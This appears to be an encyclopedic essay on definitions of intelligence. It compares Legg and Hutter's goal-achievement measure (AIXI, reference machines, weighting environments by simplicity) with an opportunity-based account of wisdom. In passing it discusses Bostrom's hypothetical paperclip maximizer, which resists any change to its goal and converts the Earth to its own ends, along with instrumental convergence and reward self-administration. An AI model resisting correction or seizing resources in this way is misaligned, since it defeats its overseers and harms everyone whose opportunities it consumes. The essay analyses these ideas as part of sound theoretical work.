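# Definitions of intelligence: achieving goals and creating opportunities for goals

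## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists use "intelligence" to mean whatever makes some people, animals and machines better than others at learning, reasoning and getting things done, but they have never agreed on a definition. In the theory of artificial intelligence, the best-known definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This goal-achievement account applies whatever the goals are. A smaller and more scattered group of writers holds the opportunity account, in which intelligence, or wisdom, lies in creating and widening opportunities to achieve goals, whether one's own or other people's.

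Two further disputes depend on the choice between the two definitions. One is whether greater intelligence brings benevolence. The other is whether accumulating energy, tools, money and knowledge is only a means to an agent's goals or part of what intelligence is.

### The paperclip case

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he describes how well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Much of its work is therefore building the means to make paperclips. The machine is competent by definition, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an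 intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also used the example in an early mailing list post. According to *paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, paperclips made a suitable example because hardly anyone would build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer, carry no emotional weight. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had a different accident in mind, in which the designers give the machine some other goal and its internal processes converge on one that looks arbitrary to humans. This history hardly matters for the definition of intelligence, since both versions end with the same agent.

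On the goal-achievement account, that agent is highly intelligent, so long as its skill carries over to different kinds of surroundings. Mark Waser, in the LessWrong post *intelligence vs wisdom*, agrees that it is intelligent by most definitions, but rates its wisdom as very low because it can achieve at most one goal. Someone who thinks that an intelligent agent also examines its goals would call it brilliant about means but stupid about its goal, which it never questions.

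The opportunity account's verdict on the machine depends on whose opportunities its defender counts, and when. While the machine builds, it greatly increases what it could do, because the energy and metal it controls would serve almost any project. Everyone else loses nearly all their opportunities. If the machine finishes by turning its own machinery into paperclips, as Waser supposes it must, neither it nor anyone else has any opportunities left.

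### Terms

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. A cook preparing dinner for friends is an agent because she tastes the soup and adds salt. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations from. For the cook, it includes the stove, the pans and the guests. In the formal accounts, the environment also returns rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. The guests' compliments are a rough equivalent.

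The cook wants her friends' company for its own sake, so their company is a final goal. She wants onions for the soup, so buying them is an instrumental goal. The difference shows if her friends cancel, because she then has no reason to buy onions. People usually have several competing final goals, and Bostrom doubts that every human has a top goal. His paperclip maker has exactly one final goal, which is also why it resists alteration. It judges every option, including changing its goal, by the goal it has now, and without that goal it would make fewer paperclips.

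An opportunity is an outcome that an agent could bring about from its current situation, whether or not it wants to. If the cook has flour, eggs and milk, she could make pancakes or noodles, and noodles are still an opportunity even if she dislikes them. A resource is a means that serves many goals, such as money, a sharp knife, a free afternoon or knowing how to make stock. Resource-building is acquiring or producing such means. A means is more of a resource the more goals it serves, so a mould that fits one shape of jelly is barely a resource, while money is almost purely one.

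Benevolence is caring about the good of others for its own sake. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheats lose customers is cooperating, and his honesty may last only as long as it pays. Someone who sits with a sick friend, with nothing to gain and nobody watching, is benevolent. Bostrom adds that a genuinely benevolent friend also wants to go on caring and would not choose to become someone who doesn't.

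Achieving a goal is different from having the ability to achieve it, and both are different from creating the opportunity to achieve it. In a footrace, the runner who wins achieves a goal. Her fitness to win is an ability, which she keeps on days when she stays at home and may have even on the day she trips and loses. The person who builds the track, who need not be a runner, creates the opportunity for that win and for every other result on the track.

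People can do little with an ability unless their circumstances let them develop it. In *Frames of Mind*, first published in 1983, the psychologist Howard Gardner (2011) observes that a child with every promise at chess will not become a great player, or even a bad one, without a chess board.

A defender of the goal-achievement account can reply that building a track is also a goal, which the builder achieves when she finishes. That is true, but how much she has achieved depends on what one counts. Suppose that thirty people a week can now race there. The builder has achieved one goal of her own, but she has put far more outcomes within people's reach, and they stay within reach even in a month when nobody runs. Much of the dispute between the two accounts is about whether counting the outcomes within reach measures anything that a suitably extended count of the builder's own goals would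 miss.

### What a definition can be

People who argue about the paperclip maker often mean different things by "definition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds. Some report usage, and these are open to objection if they don't fit what speakers mean. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. Nobody has built a paperclip maker, so the case tests definitions of intelligence only for intensional adequacy, the more demanding standard. People also have less practice using their intuitions to judge cases that are merely possible.

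A stipulation, by contrast, assigns a meaning to a word without having to match earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is an invented word, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then rational by definition, so we can be certain of this without observing one.

An explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, falls between the two. It replaces an inexact everyday concept with an exact one that keeps the important uses and may drop others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* illustrates this with the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Under this definition, Pluto is no longer a planet but the other eight still are. The union was choosing a clearer, slightly less familiar concept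 rather than responding to a discovery that Pluto was smaller than astronomers had believed.

Carnap judged explications by four requirements. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though it may differ considerably. It should be exact, with rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful in formulating many general laws. Finally, it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

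Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies these requirements to rival definitions of intelligence. He points out that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would fail the similarity requirement, however well it met the others. He also repeats Carnap's example of the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists gave up some similarity to the older usage for a concept that supports more laws. An explication should be judged by whether it is more satisfactory than another, and Chen quotes Carnap's warning that asking whether one "is right or wrong makes no good sense".

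Legg and Hutter's definition is best read as an explication. It is short, so it does well on simplicity. It does even better on exactness, because they have turned it into a formula that sums an agent's performance over all computable environments. It does less well on similarity, at least for people who hesitate to call the paperclip maker intelligent. Fruitfulness is harder to judge because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Carnap never explained how to count general laws, when trivial rewording can turn one law into any number. An opportunity account has to meet the same four requirements, and "widening opportunities" is not exact until someone says how to measure it.

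People who disagree about intelligence may also have different concepts in mind. Carnap found that scholars who argued about "probability" mostly meant one of two things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis or the relative frequency of an event in the long run. He thought that no wider concept covers both. The word "intelligence" may likewise refer to two different things, skill at reaching goals and skill at opening up possibilities.

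The philosopher Peter Strawson raised the more general worry that someone who answers a question about an everyday concept by substituting a scientific one has changed the subject. This worry applies to the question of whether intelligent beings tend to be kind. A person who asks it is using "intelligent" in its everyday sense, so a result about a formula answers her question only if someone shows that the formula captures that sense.

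### Why a stipulation does not predict behaviour

Suppose someone defines "intelligent" so that only benevolent agents qualify. Every intelligent agent is then benevolent by definition, but this does not stop any machine from harming people. The paperclip maker would behave as it did before, even though it would no longer count as intelligent.

Conversely, defining intelligence as goal achievement alone leaves kindness out of the definition, but it doesn't settle whether the capable machines people build will be kind. Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, therefore needs an argument about possible minds as well as a definition of intelligence.

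One of Waser's readers on LessWrong found a good way to check for this mistake. Waser had distinguished intelligence, consciousness and wisdom by the kind of goals involved, and had called for artificial wisdom. The reader replaced the three words with nonsense ones and thought nothing remained except a decision to use "wisdom" for whatever makes an AI safe. Waser restated his three kinds of mind in the nonsense words and replied that he had defined wisdom by the number and variety of a mind's goals, which is a different property from safety. The exchange thus moved from labels to what a mind with such goals would do, which a definition alone cannot answer.

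*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the point with a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry of combustion. If machines were to cover the planet with their own infrastructure, refusing to call them "intelligent" would not make people any safer. The page uses the word for capabilities, whatever internal process produces them, and treats it as a label for something that people can observe but do not yet understand well.

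Definitions still matter in practice, because engineers design systems to do well on what they measure. A definition can also help make predictions once somebody has found a law connecting the property it defines to behaviour. The evidence then supports the law rather than the definition.

### What people have meant by the word

Legg and Hutter's collection contains 71 definitions: 18 collective definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The word "goal" appears in nine of the AI researchers' definitions, two of the psychologists' and none of the collective ones. A few other definitions include the idea without the word. The psychologist J. P. Das, for example, writes of planning one's behaviour "with an end in view". The collective definitions are mostly about other things, such as learning, which 12 of the 18 mention.

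Legg and Hutter extract three common features from this material. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, relates to the agent's success at some goal or objective, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different objectives and environments. They regard learning and understanding as implicit in their own definition because both help an agent succeed.

That step is only one possible interpretation. Learning also widens what an agent could do, including things it has no wish to do, so a defender of the opportunity account could cite the same dictionary entries as support. The collection is also not a poll. It includes Legg and Hutter's own definition, and they concede that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively correct. The count supports only the narrower claim that goal achievement is a common idea among AI researchers and a much less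 common one elsewhere, at least explicitly.

The definitions in the collection also differ on whether intelligence involves morality. The psychologist Cyril Burt calls intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral", which would allow the paperclip maker to count as intelligent. Another psychologist, Stoddard, lists "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity, which would probably exclude it.

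Traces of the opportunity account are rarer. H. Woodrow's definition, "the capacity to acquire capacity", is one, since it mentions no goal and describes an agent that increases what it can do. Gardner gives a clearer one in *Frames of Mind*, where he says a human intellectual competence must entail the skills to solve problems and make effective products, and also "the potential for finding or creating problems", which in his view prepares the ground for new knowledge. The sentence that Legg and Hutter take from him, about solving problems and creating products that a culture values, leaves out this last requirement.

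This requirement is one reason he doesn't count face recognition as an intelligence, since it offers few opportunities to find problems. But he acknowledges that some cultures place little value on new questions, and he is describing human abilities that a culture values, not a scale for ranking all possible agents. The opportunity account also requires more than finding a problem. A mathematician who poses a good conjecture gives her colleagues something to attempt, but none of them may be able to prove it.

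## Intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across environments

Gardner wanted an account of intelligence to include finding problems. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) take the problems as given and ask how well an agent handles them. They express the three parts of their informal definition (an agent, its goals and a wide range of environments) mathematically, and derive a measure that could in principle assign a single number to a fly, a person or a computer program.

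Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends only on an agent's results. Many psychologists define intelligence by listing capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, so an agent that got the same results by means no human has would be just as intelligent.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is the same kind of rule for the next observation and reward.

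Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a different guess may be better. Nobody tells the player about the bias, but a good player works it out after a number of rounds and changes her guess.

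Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per round and sticks to it, while another experiments for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36. The second catches up at round 640 and is ahead from then on. Researchers usually handle this by discounting, which means multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks with delay, but then the ranking depends on the factor. With a factor of 0.95 per round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead.

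Legg and Hutter wanted one definition rather than a different one for each discount factor, so they included only environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1. Each environment then determines the relative importance of early and late rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.

### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter's "wide range" consists of every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. They give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

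They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over all the environments:

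Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a rich and unpredictable world that returns the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. The weights depend on how long a description the environment needs, not on how long a description a good way of behaving in it needs.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity, which nobody can check completely either. A practical test would sample some environments and replace K with something computable, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time.

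Legg and Hutter can still rank simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no pattern. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, also scores very low despite playing superb chess, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It ranks below a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A learner that also tracks its own recent actions ranks higher still, because it can discover, for example, that rewards come from alternating between up and down. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they think it possible that some learning algorithms would come close to a human score or exceed it.

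### Why AIXI scores highest

The weighted sum treats the environment as a random draw, with the weights as probabilities. The agent has to act without knowing which environment was drawn, and its score is the total reward it would get on average across the possible draws.

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that maximises this quantity. AIXI uses the weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. After each observation, it shifts belief towards the environments that made the observation likely and drops those that ruled it out. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. No agent can score higher, more or less by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to fit AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the general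 result that an agent has the maximum score if and only if it acts optimally on the beliefs that supply the weights.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute K, which is uncomputable. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. If rewards in the distant future count for very little, an agent can follow a huge look-up table of AIXI's actions for enough early rounds and do anything after that.

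### A worked example

An example with three environments shows the effect of the weights. K is uncomputable, so the complexities here are assumed. On one computer, environments A, B and C have complexities 2, 3 and 5, and on another all three have complexity 3. A specialist gets the full reward in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Weight on the first computer | Weight on the second computer | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
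| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |

On the first computer, the specialist scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 and narrowly beats the generalist, which scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244. On the second computer, the generalist wins with 0.6 × 3/8 = 0.225 against the specialist's 0.125.

The formula can favour a specialist over a generalist, even though it ranks Deep Blue low. The specialist wins on the first computer because its speciality is the simplest environment, which has more weight than the other two together. The value of breadth therefore depends on the weights, and so does the ideal agent. If these two ways of behaving were the only ones available, AIXI would act as the specialist on the first computer and as the generalist on the second.

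### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator, so changing the machine can lengthen the shortest descriptions by no more than the length of the translator. This partly defends their measure by limiting how far the weights can change. But in the example, the order reverses even though no complexity changes by more than two bits and no weight by more than a factor of four. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

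Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. One of their proofs starts with the first action taken by AIXI when it is built on a particular machine. In one environment, that action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. Suppose the weights are then changed to put 99 per cent on this environment and spread the rest over all the others. AIXI, which still uses the original machine's weights, scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

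Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can be made to act foolishly by changing its initial beliefs while leaving the scoring alone. They choose any computable rule of behaviour, such as always doing nothing, and give AIXI a strong initial belief that the world is normal as long as it follows the rule, but that a single departure means no reward ever again. AIXI will keep to the rule while it brings even a modest reward, so it never discovers that the threat is empty. This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible result under the original weights, while an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest under weights that match AIXI's new beliefs. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

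One can object that these machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should be regarded as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One could require short translators in both directions between a candidate and some standard machine. But both translators can be short even for a machine that ties AIXI to the rule "do nothing". One can be as short as seven bits if the tolerance is 0.01, and the length of the other grows with the complexity of the rule, which is about as simple as a rule can be. The requirement also depends on somebody choosing a standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by letting machines simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

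Leike and Hutter had to design their worst-case examples, which do not prove that sensible choices of machine would disagree much about real agents. But the formula gives no way to tell sensible machines from rigged ones. Legg and Hutter's explication, in Carnap's sense, becomes exact only when someone chooses a machine, and so far people have had to rely on their own judgement to do so.

### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

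In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to weighting environments by simplicity, whichever machine is used to define it. As economists who study decisions based on incomplete data, they welcome the idea of judging an agent by its performance across many environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people differ enormously in how they interpret it. Even with an agreed meaning, they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, with particles making up galaxies and individuals making up nations.

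Legg and Hutter argue for Occam's razor mostly by appealing to what people regard as intelligent. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but people who set intelligence tests mark 58 as wrong. In another example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins a note each time she says "Yes" and loses one each time she says "No". By the thirteenth round any intelligent player says "Yes", not knowing that this time the man will shoot her for it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows. An intelligence measure should therefore reward the use of Occam's razor on average,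 even if it sometimes leads to disaster.

This answers the charge of vagueness, since K is precise once the machine is fixed, but it doesn't answer the other complaint. Test-setters' preference for 10 shows that people associate the razor with intelligence, not that the world is simple. If the world isn't simple, an agent could score highly and still do badly in it.

A better argument for the weights comes from arithmetic. Only finitely many environments have descriptions below any given length, while infinitely many have longer ones, so any set of weights with a finite total must eventually shrink toward zero as complexity grows. That much of the razor is unavoidable, but it doesn't determine the order of the first million environments, or the first trillion. The weights also have to be unequal because, roughly, David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem implies that all methods do equally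 well on average if every possible problem counts the same. When critics cite the theorem against universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply because their weights are unequal.

Dominitz and Manski point to decision rules that use no weights. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. In the worked example, the generalist's worst reward is 0.6 and the specialist's is 0. The minimax-regret rule compares each option with the best one available in each environment, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The generalist falls short by at most 0.4, in A, and the specialist by at most 0.6, in B and C. Both rules therefore pick the generalist on either computer.

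Maximin and minimax regret work here because there are only three environments. If all computable environments are included, one of them returns no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has a worst case of 0 and maximin cannot rank them. Minimax regret cannot rank agents that never act at random either. For each of these agents, one of Leike and Hutter's environments returns nothing after the first action the agent actually takes and the full reward after any other, so the largest shortfall is 1 for all of them. Someone therefore has to narrow the range of environments before using either rule.

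Dominitz and Manski suggest regarding intelligence as a general ability to do this narrowing, by specifying a realistic set of possible environments that neither rests on unjustified assumptions nor ignores credible information. They admit that this shifts the vagueness to the words "realistic" and "credible". Legg and Hutter fix the range of environments themselves and score the agent on it, whereas on this view the agent has to specify the range, and it shows its intelligence partly by which possibilities it takes seriously.

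### Resources

Two agents may get the same results using very different amounts of resources. Legg and Hutter ignore this difference, and say that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is a fact of nature, every real agent faces it anyway, so the definition need not mention it. If it is not a fact of nature and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And no one would call a rat with human-level learning more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

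Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) that a measure of intelligence should account for the resources an agent uses. He calls Legg and Hutter's concept "optimization power", an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences, and proposes dividing it by the resources used. If two agents have about the same power, he thinks the one that needs far fewer resources is optimising more intelligently. The idea comes from an October 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky. According to a summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one could instead divide by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the agent.

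Dividing optimisation by resources requires units for both. Yudkowsky measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the share of possible outcomes that the agent would consider at least as good as the one it achieved. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he considers one mind that gets 40 bits out of a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits out of two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, so division makes them equally intelligent, even though 40 bits means achieving an outcome in about the best trillionth of those possible and 80 bits means the best trillionth of that trillionth. Hanson had objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that it is "a very naive method".

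The ratio also has the awkward implication that a machine becomes a third less intelligent if it doubles its optimisation power by tripling its hardware. If it could repeat this step often enough, it might be able to take over the world while its measured intelligence fell towards zero.

The disagreement is partly about which of two quantities to call intelligence. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency matters, and describe the search for the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI research. Their measure also reflects one kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns from fewer observations generally collects more reward. Still, the choice of definition affects whether some systems count as intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every answer in an enormous table, and many people feel that it isn't really intelligent.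 Legg and Hutter say that they do not care how such a machine works if it succeeds across a wide range of environments. It would score close to zero on Muehlhauser's definition because its table is so large.

Muehlhauser doesn't say whether the resources an agent builds count among the resources it has used. Suppose an agent starts with a spade and ends up running a factory. If only the spade counts, the factory is evidence of great intelligence. But if the factory counts too, building it may lower the agent's intelligence on Muehlhauser's definition, even though the agent planned and built it unaided.

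He admits that his definition is vague, and in a footnote he sketches a more precise one, with a standard range of preferences, a standard range of environments and a penalty for resource use. It would weight the preferences and environments by what people care about, so skill at science would count for more than skill at abstract painting, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole. This would avoid the dispute about reference machines by giving up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure that doesn't depend on human interests.

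### Ability without inclination

Legg and Hutter's informal definition describes intelligence as an ability, but their formula adds up the rewards an agent is expected to collect. An agent that could do well but doesn't try therefore gets the same low score as one that can't. Most people distinguish an ability from its use. If a bored child who can solve a puzzle leaves the page blank, most would say that her intelligence is unaffected.

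They write that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having a goal or any desire to act on its surroundings, but that its intelligence would then be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". The kind of intelligence that interests them appears only when an agent actively pursues a goal.

That is a reasonable position for engineers who want machines that work. But an agent's behaviour can show intelligence that its score doesn't reflect. Leike and Hutter describe what they call AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimises its expected reward. It needs the same grasp of every environment as AIXI, because reliably avoiding reward takes as much skill as reliably getting it. It would get the highest score if its preference were reversed, but instead it gets the lowest, below an agent that acts at random. Yet anyone watching could see that its failures were too consistent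 to be accidents.

The bored child is therefore a counterexample to the formula more than to the sentence it formalises. One could repair the formula by asking what an agent would achieve if it wanted the rewards. That would require changing what an agent wants without changing its abilities, but the formula has no separate terms for wants and abilities, since π is a single rule linking histories to actions. Testers have a similar problem with animals. They cannot explain a task to a rat, so they reward it with food, and a rat that does poorly may have been unable to solve the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

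### Where the goal comes from

In this framework an agent receives its goals from outside. Legg and Hutter (2006) explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that building a goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude every agent without language. A reward signal avoids both problems. In one sense the agent always has the same goal, to get reward, but since anything can trigger a reward, this can mean winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another.

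They acknowledge that this is a simplification. Rewards are an interpretation of events, and in humans this happens inside the body, as with the pain of touching something hot. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that monitored the environment and rewarded the agent. For convenience, they treat that system as part of the environment. They cannot let the agent control it, because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to people taking drugs.

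As a result, the score doesn't measure which goals an agent would choose for itself or how worthwhile those goals would be. Rivals of the goal-achievement account attack this feature more than any other. They include advocates of open-ended intelligence, who think an intelligent agent forms its goals as it goes along.

The paperclip maker shows how far the formula is from the informal definition on this point. It pursues its own goal regardless of the reward signal. In an environment that rewards cures for diseases, it would keep making paperclips and earn almost no reward, even if it could easily have found the cures. So the formula, taken literally, gives Bostrom's superintelligence a low score. To recover the usual verdict that it is highly intelligent, we have to bring back the separate goal system and set it to count paperclips. The machine would then score very well wherever paperclips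 can be made. This score measures how well it pursues its goal, and an equally capable machine devoted to curing diseases would do about as well when scored by its own goal.

Although the formula has no term for resources, an agent that builds them up can score higher. Legg and Hutter's example of planning ahead is a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and then slide down in round k+1 for a reward of 2^(−k−1). An agent that always rests collects 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16 in total. One that alternates between climbing and sliding collects 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The climber gives up reward now to reach a position that is worth more later, and V counts the later reward in full.

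Height on a slide serves only one goal, and means that serve several goals can raise an agent's score even more. Suppose that two environments, each of complexity 3, look identical at first, but one later rewards making jelly and the other making soup. An agent that spends the first round getting a jelly mould gets 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, which adds 0.125 to its score. An agent that spends the round earning money can buy what it needs in either environment. If it gets 0.8 in each, it adds 0.2 to its score. Earning money scores higher because the agent has to act before it knows which goal will be rewarded. Similar reasoning underlies instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means.

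However, the measure counts only the reward that the money brings, not the money itself. Suppose an environment returns no reward after round ten. Two agents have collected the same total by then, but one has also filled a storeroom with tools and food, while the other has nothing left. They get the same score for that environment. A defender of the opportunity account would rate the first agent higher, because it could still do many things that the second could not.

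## Wisdom as achieving as many and as varied goals as possible

Legg and Hutter's formula does not count stored resources that could serve further goals. Waser wants a mind to keep further goals within reach, but in his LessWrong post on intelligence and wisdom, he still defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and treats widening opportunities as part of wisdom.

### The missing word

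Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Waser thinks this definition lacks a word before "goals". With "specified" it defines intelligence, with "personal" it defines consciousness, and with "maximal" it defines wisdom. On these definitions, the three abilities differ only in which goals they concern.

He starts with familiar examples, such as a brilliant person who smokes, or the smartest person you know, who can't work out how to be happy. He writes that intelligence helps people achieve the goals they are conscious of, while wisdom helps them achieve goals they have overlooked or don't know they have. The smoker may be excellent at his job and at finding cigarettes at midnight, but still do nothing about his wish to see his grandchildren grow up.

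The examples can also be explained without a special class of goals. One of Waser's readers pointed out that people ordinarily distinguish intelligence from rationality and from knowledge, and that good decisions require all three. Perhaps the smoker knows the risks but fails to act on that knowledge, which would be a lapse of rationality.

Waser explained the adjectives "specified", "personal" and "maximal" in the comments, after several readers complained that he had not done so. Specified goals are few, and somebody fixes them in advance, ideally so that they have only one interpretation. Personal goals are slightly more numerous and less precise, and the mind that has them regards them as its property and can reinterpret or change them. Maximal goals include as many different things as the mind can think of, and it doesn't regard any of them as its property. For example, a satnav has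 a specified goal, while a teenager has personal goals. A good librarian at work comes closest to having maximal goals, since she wants every visitor to find what they came for, whether it is a thriller or a guide to tax law.

These explanations vary the number of goals together with whether the goals can change and whose they are. A hospital robot that fills 10,000 prescriptions a day has many fixed goals. A monk may have a single goal that he reinterprets all his life and doesn't think of as his own. Neither fits any of Waser's three kinds. These cases support a reader who found nothing obviously false in the post but thought it divided concepts in an unnatural way.

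The definition of "consciousness" is the least successful of the three. When a reader asked how it related to the usual meaning of the word, Waser answered that consciousness is a person's awareness, that it focuses on a small number of her goals, and that he was using simple English in standard ways. But a patient who is paralysed and in pain may be fully conscious yet unable to achieve any of her goals. The definition therefore fails Carnap's similarity requirement, though the account of wisdom doesn't depend on that definition.

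"Maximal" changes the original definition more than the other two words do. Legg and Hutter already want an agent to cope with many goals, since each environment can reward something different, but their formula scores the agent in each environment separately. A taxi driver who can take any passenger anywhere is versatile in this way. Waser's wisdom requires serving many goals in the same world, as a planner does when she draws a bus route for forty people with different destinations. Unlike the taxi driver, who takes one passenger at a time, she has to decide what to do when their wishes conflict.

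### From goals to opportunities

Waser ends his post by calling for an "artificial wisdom" that would maximise both its own goals and those of others. It would prefer goals that make more goals achievable, and would be biased against goals that limit the creation or fulfilment of other goals.

This preference leads him from achieving goals to creating opportunities for them. If the aim is to fulfil as many goals as possible, an action matters for what it makes possible as well as for its immediate result. Teaching a child to read and burning down the school each achieve one goal, but the first makes thousands of other goals possible while the second prevents thousands.

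The bias against limiting goals also settles some conflicts between people's goals. A mind that tried to achieve everybody's goals would have to include a poisoner's goal of killing someone. His victim would lose the chance to achieve almost everything else she wanted, so the bias counts heavily against helping him.

It is less clear whether Waser values opportunities that nobody uses. Suppose a town can pay for either a fireworks display or a public workshop. The fireworks would fulfil the wishes of 200 people. The workshop would fulfil the wishes of 50 and make 300 further projects possible, of which people would finish 100. If only fulfilled goals count, the fireworks display is the better choice, by 200 to 150. If unfinished projects count too, the workshop is the better choice, by 350 to 200.

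Waser's wording mostly suggests counting fulfilled goals, because he prefers the enabling goals for the sake of what they enable. Opportunities are then valuable only as means, so an opportunity that nobody takes is worth nothing. But he also objects to limits on creating goals, which suggests that a new goal has some value before anyone has achieved it.

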